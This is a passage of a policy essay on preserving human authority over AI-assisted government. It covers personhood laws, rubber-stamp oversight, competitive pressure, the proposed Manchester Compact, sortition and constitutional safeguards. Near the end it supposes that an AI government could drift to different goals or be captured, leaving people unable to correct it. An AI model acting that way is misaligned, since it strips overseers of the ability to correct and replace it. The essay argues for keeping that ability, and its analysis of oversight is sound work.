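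Italy has a stricter rule for judges. Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025) explains that courts may use AI for administration, but only a judge may interpret the law, assess the facts and adopt measures. Humans also remain responsible for decisions by public authorities. The AI law took effect on 10 October 2025, as Managing IP's *New Italian law on artificial intelligence effective as of 10 October 2025* reports.

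Several American states have instead passed laws denying AI legal personhood, meaning the legal rights and obligations of a person. Since May 2024, Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) has barred public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, land, plants, animals or the weather. Idaho passed a similar law in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which adds that an animal rights group is challenging Utah's law in court. Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, "person" in Tennessee's laws no longer includes AI, software or any type of machine. Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* was still in committee that month.

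These laws stop an AI system from owning property or holding office in its own name, but they don't require a human to decide anything. A Utah agency could let software make all its decisions without treating the software as a person. In 2026, Oklahoma considered one bill that denied AI personhood and another, described in Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), that required human oversight of high-risk decisions by state agencies. Both passed the state House and died in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The state did pass a narrower law that bars schools from using AI as the main basis for grading pupils or making them repeat a year.

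The sponsors of Tennessee's law were worried about AI candidates, and Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions attempts to run AI for office in Wyoming and abroad. The Wyoming candidate was a man, Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make every decision. He lost, but if he had won, a ban on AI personhood would not have stopped him from keeping his promise. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so a human still held the legal role.

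### How human approval becomes empty

Signing documents can become a business. In the 1990s many companies appointed directors who lived on Sark, a small island in the English Channel, so that they would appear to be run from outside Britain. An official review in 1998 estimated that Sark's roughly 600 residents held about 15,000 directorships. The companies had human directors, but many of them probably knew very little about what they were signing.

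Human approval can also become a formality when the person has no time to consider each case. American insurers normally need a doctor's decision before they refuse a claim on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software at the insurer Cigna picked out claims to refuse and that doctors signed the refusals in batches. According to the report, they refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and said the process helped it pay doctors faster.

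Suppose the law requires a human official to approve each decision, and one official is given 400 in a seven-hour day, which leaves 63 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the official can check 21 and has to sign the other 379 almost unread. Checking all 400 would take 19 more officials. Whoever sets the workload therefore decides whether officials have time to check what they approve, and can change that workload without changing the law.

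Expertise helps people notice AI errors, but not reliably. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Human expertise may also decline once AI does most of the work that people used to learn from.

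A government can also choose people who will not refuse. In 2012 Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The EU's highest court ruled within the year that this was illegal discrimination, but the government had already filled many of the posts. A rule that judges must be human would not have prevented this, because the replacements were human. Random selection stops a government from choosing jurors this way, as long as nobody tampers with the list.

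### How often people overrule a machine

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil liberties group, found that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The clerks had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their superiors. The government abandoned the system in 2019 after losing in the constitutional court.

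American judges have been much more independent. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges there to consider a computed risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found that this changed their decisions at first, but they gradually returned to their old habits. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who handled reports of child neglect also used a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the families, so they could form their own view.

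People seem most willing to overrule a machine when they have their own information and a secure job. Those who rarely overrule it may still be checking its answers, because the software may be right nearly every time. Planting mistakes and counting how many of them people catch is a better test than the refusal rate. Airports already do this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff check. A court or ministry could also give a random sample of cases to people who haven't seen the machine's answer and compare the results.

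Most laws require nothing like this. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are usually unable to do what these policies expect of them. He warned that an ineffective overseer can make matters worse by reassuring the public and taking the blame when the software fails. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they use the software.

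### What the human step costs

Competition puts pressure on even a well-designed rule. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine imagine a company that tries out an AI system that does one junior employee's work for $10,000 a year. Within a year, the system outperforms the staff, and human involvement slows it down and makes the results worse. A company that keeps its employees anyway then faces the same pressure from cheaper rivals, whether it keeps them by choice or under a union contract.

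Fines can make it unprofitable to break a rule that requires human reviewers, but only if offenders are caught often enough. For most breaches of its rules on high-risk systems, the AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 2 billion euros that could save 40 million a year by dropping its human reviewers would face a fine of at most 60 million. If it had a 25 per cent chance of being caught, it would expect to lose only 15 million, so it would gain by breaking the rule. Inspectors would have to catch more than two-thirds of offenders to deter it. As AI improves, the saving will probably grow faster than the fine.

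No court can fine a powerful state in this way. If human decisions slowed a country's growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, a rival that started out equal would be 4 per cent richer after twenty years, which most countries could tolerate. If they slowed it by 3 points, the rival would be about 80 per cent richer. *The Intelligence Curse* cites an argument by MacInnes and colleagues (2024) that states can't freely choose how to organise themselves, because they need a structure that can compete. For example, bronze was scarce, so it favoured small elites who fought from chariots, while cheaper iron later armed large numbers of foot soldiers. A new technology can therefore spread a form of government most people would not choose.

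President Trump has cited the race with China as a reason to challenge state laws on AI. His order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI rules that were more than "minimally burdensome". But by June 2026, according to HPPR, the White House had given no sign that it had sued any state or withheld money, and many states were still passing AI laws.

Some public roles face much less competition than others, and roles reserved for humans are most likely to last where nobody can take their business elsewhere. A murder trial that takes three weeks instead of three seconds hardly weakens a country against its rivals, and the defendant can't take the case to a faster court abroad. A country also loses little if its parliament needs a month to pass a law, except in an emergency. But companies with a commercial dispute can often choose who settles it.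 In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves such disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator for some construction cases, with a human who reviews and signs each decision. If another service dropped the human and charged less, many companies would probably use it.

### The Manchester Compact

Rivals could also agree to bear the same cost. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to agree while it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. It would have four parts:

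- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact is still a proposal. It would help countries share the burden of keeping people in control, because each would know that its rivals had promised to do the same. But the announcement does not mention penalties or reserve any particular decision for humans. A government could keep the first promise by having a reliable way to switch off its AI systems, even if those systems ran its courts and ministries.

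The G20's recent record suggests that countries agree most easily when an agreement requires little of them. In September 2026 all its members, including China and Russia, backed an American plan for light regulation of AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). G20 (2026) describes the plan's objectives as voluntary. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that members still disagreed about oversight and safety. At the previous year's summit in Johannesburg, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that humans must keep final responsibility for decisions, according to Deccan Herald's *G20 summit*. The American government opposed international control of AI.

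The United States and China, though rivals, have agreed to reserve one decision for humans. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, an agreement cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Requiring a human has few drawbacks for either country here, because the decision almost never arises and both fear a launch by mistake. Neither can check that the other is keeping its word. For a wider agreement, countries could start with promises that outsiders can verify, such as keeping jury trials, which foreign observers can watch. Observers can't easily tell whether an official has read a file before signing it.

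### Choosing legislators by lot

Carvalho would choose some legislators and minor officials at random from the population, as juries are chosen and as ancient Athens chose its councils and many of its officials. He divides the work of government into running things well and deciding whose interests to serve. Amateurs are worse at running things, but Carvalho thinks AI will make human expertise less important for that work, while making it more likely that a small elite takes control of deciding whose interests to serve.

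Suppose AI companies have the support of 60 per cent of a chamber of 300 elected members. If citizens chosen by lot took 100 of the seats, the companies would have the support of 120 of the 200 elected members and need 31 of the citizens for a majority. They might persuade that many to back an ordinary bill, but probably not one that hurt most people. The citizens would also have no campaigns to fund, though somebody could still bribe them or offer them jobs afterwards.

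Ireland and France have both tried assemblies of randomly chosen citizens. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended allowing abortion, and voters removed the constitutional ban the following year. In France, President Macron promised to put forward the climate proposals of 150 citizens unchanged, but later dropped or weakened many. Both assemblies could only advise. Members chosen by lot would have leverage of their own only if their votes counted in making law.

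Newcomers would depend heavily on whoever briefed them, and if every briefing came from the same AI system, 100 citizens might be no more independent than one. Drago and Laine's proposals could help. They want AI that follows each user's wishes, cheap models that people can run themselves, and tools that track lobbying. They also want stricter rules on campaign money and corruption, and faster courts and legislatures, because a president with AI could otherwise act before anyone had time to object. They admit that helping people work alongside AI will not keep them economically useful permanently, but hope it will leave time to strengthen these institutions.

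Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets, running companies or sitting on their boards. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires every director to be human. But a human director can have little real control over a company, as the directors of Sark show. A ban on owning assets might be harder to evade, because it would leave any profit with a human or a company that the state could tax.

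Carvalho's other main proposal is a competition policy that limits power as well as prices. Regulators usually look at a company's share of one market, which can miss much of what one person controls. In Carvalho's example, someone buys 51 per cent of a company worth 100 billion dollars. That company buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth 10 billion each, and each of those does the same with ten companies worth 1 billion each. The buyer now controls companies worth 300 billion but is entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits. Carvalho wants regulators to trace such chains before approving a merger.

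Breaking up concentrated power would make it harder for one company to dictate the law. But more competition would put companies under more pressure to drop slow human steps, so this policy would need to come with rules that bind them all.

### Putting the rule in a constitution

A legislature that creates a reserved role can also abolish it, but constitutional protection makes this harder. An amendment to the American constitution needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so if the constitution guaranteed human legislators and judges, any 13 states could block a repeal. People would have to win this protection while politicians still needed them, because adding a rule takes as large a majority as removing one. Carvalho also advises acting before the groups that would gain from AI have organised to defend their interests.

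A constitution still needs people to enforce it. The Fifteenth Amendment remained part of the Constitution during the decades when southern states kept Black citizens from voting. A role reserved for humans is safer if any decision made without them is automatically void. If a conviction without a human jury had no legal effect, the defendant's lawyer would have a reason to point out the breach, so enforcement would not depend on an inspector. The prison would still need to comply with a court order to release the defendant.

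Permanent rules can also be wrong. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, objects that the state laws on AI personhood contain no date for reconsidering them, although scientists have not settled whether AI could become conscious. He suggests that such laws expire after ten years unless lawmakers renew them. That seems sensible for a law about what AI is, but it would be risky for one that reserves a role for humans, because the law could lapse after people had lost the leverage to renew it. A constitution could reserve verdicts and votes for humans while leaving open whether AI deserves other rights.

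### The case for letting AI decide

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that keeping humans in charge could be a serious mistake, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI could govern much better. He compares insisting on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make important ones. But he wants strong evidence first that the AI is trustworthy.

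There is some evidence that adding a human can make decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Supporters of reserved roles have to accept that a compulsory human decision will harm some patients and claimants if an AI system diagnoses disease or assesses benefit claims more accurately than any doctor or official.

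The best reply is that good decisions today do not give people the power to correct bad ones later. Drago and Laine make this point about a single benevolent ruler of the world. If that ruler became corrupt, or a bad successor took over, nobody could do anything about it. The same applies to an AI government that starts out trustworthy, since a new version might have different goals or somebody might gain control of it.

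Suppose human government produces benefits of 70 a year and AI government produces 100, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI fails and produces nothing from then on. Over a century, the AI would produce an average of about 63 a year, less than the humans. The average would rise to about 95 if people could notice and fix a failure within five years, or if the yearly chance of failure were only 0.1 per cent, even without any correction. Davidson's case is therefore strong if AI is extremely reliable, but nobody can yet show that it is. Until then, people do best in this example by letting AI make many decisions while keeping the power to overrule and replace it.

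Keeping human influence would require reserving far fewer roles than if humans had to make every decision. AI could assess taxes and draft laws, while people kept the final vote on legislation, the verdict in criminal trials and the authority to withdraw an AI system. People would also have to stay capable of using these powers. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their skills. Judges and legislators might likewise have to decide some cases and write some laws without AI, even when AI would do it better.
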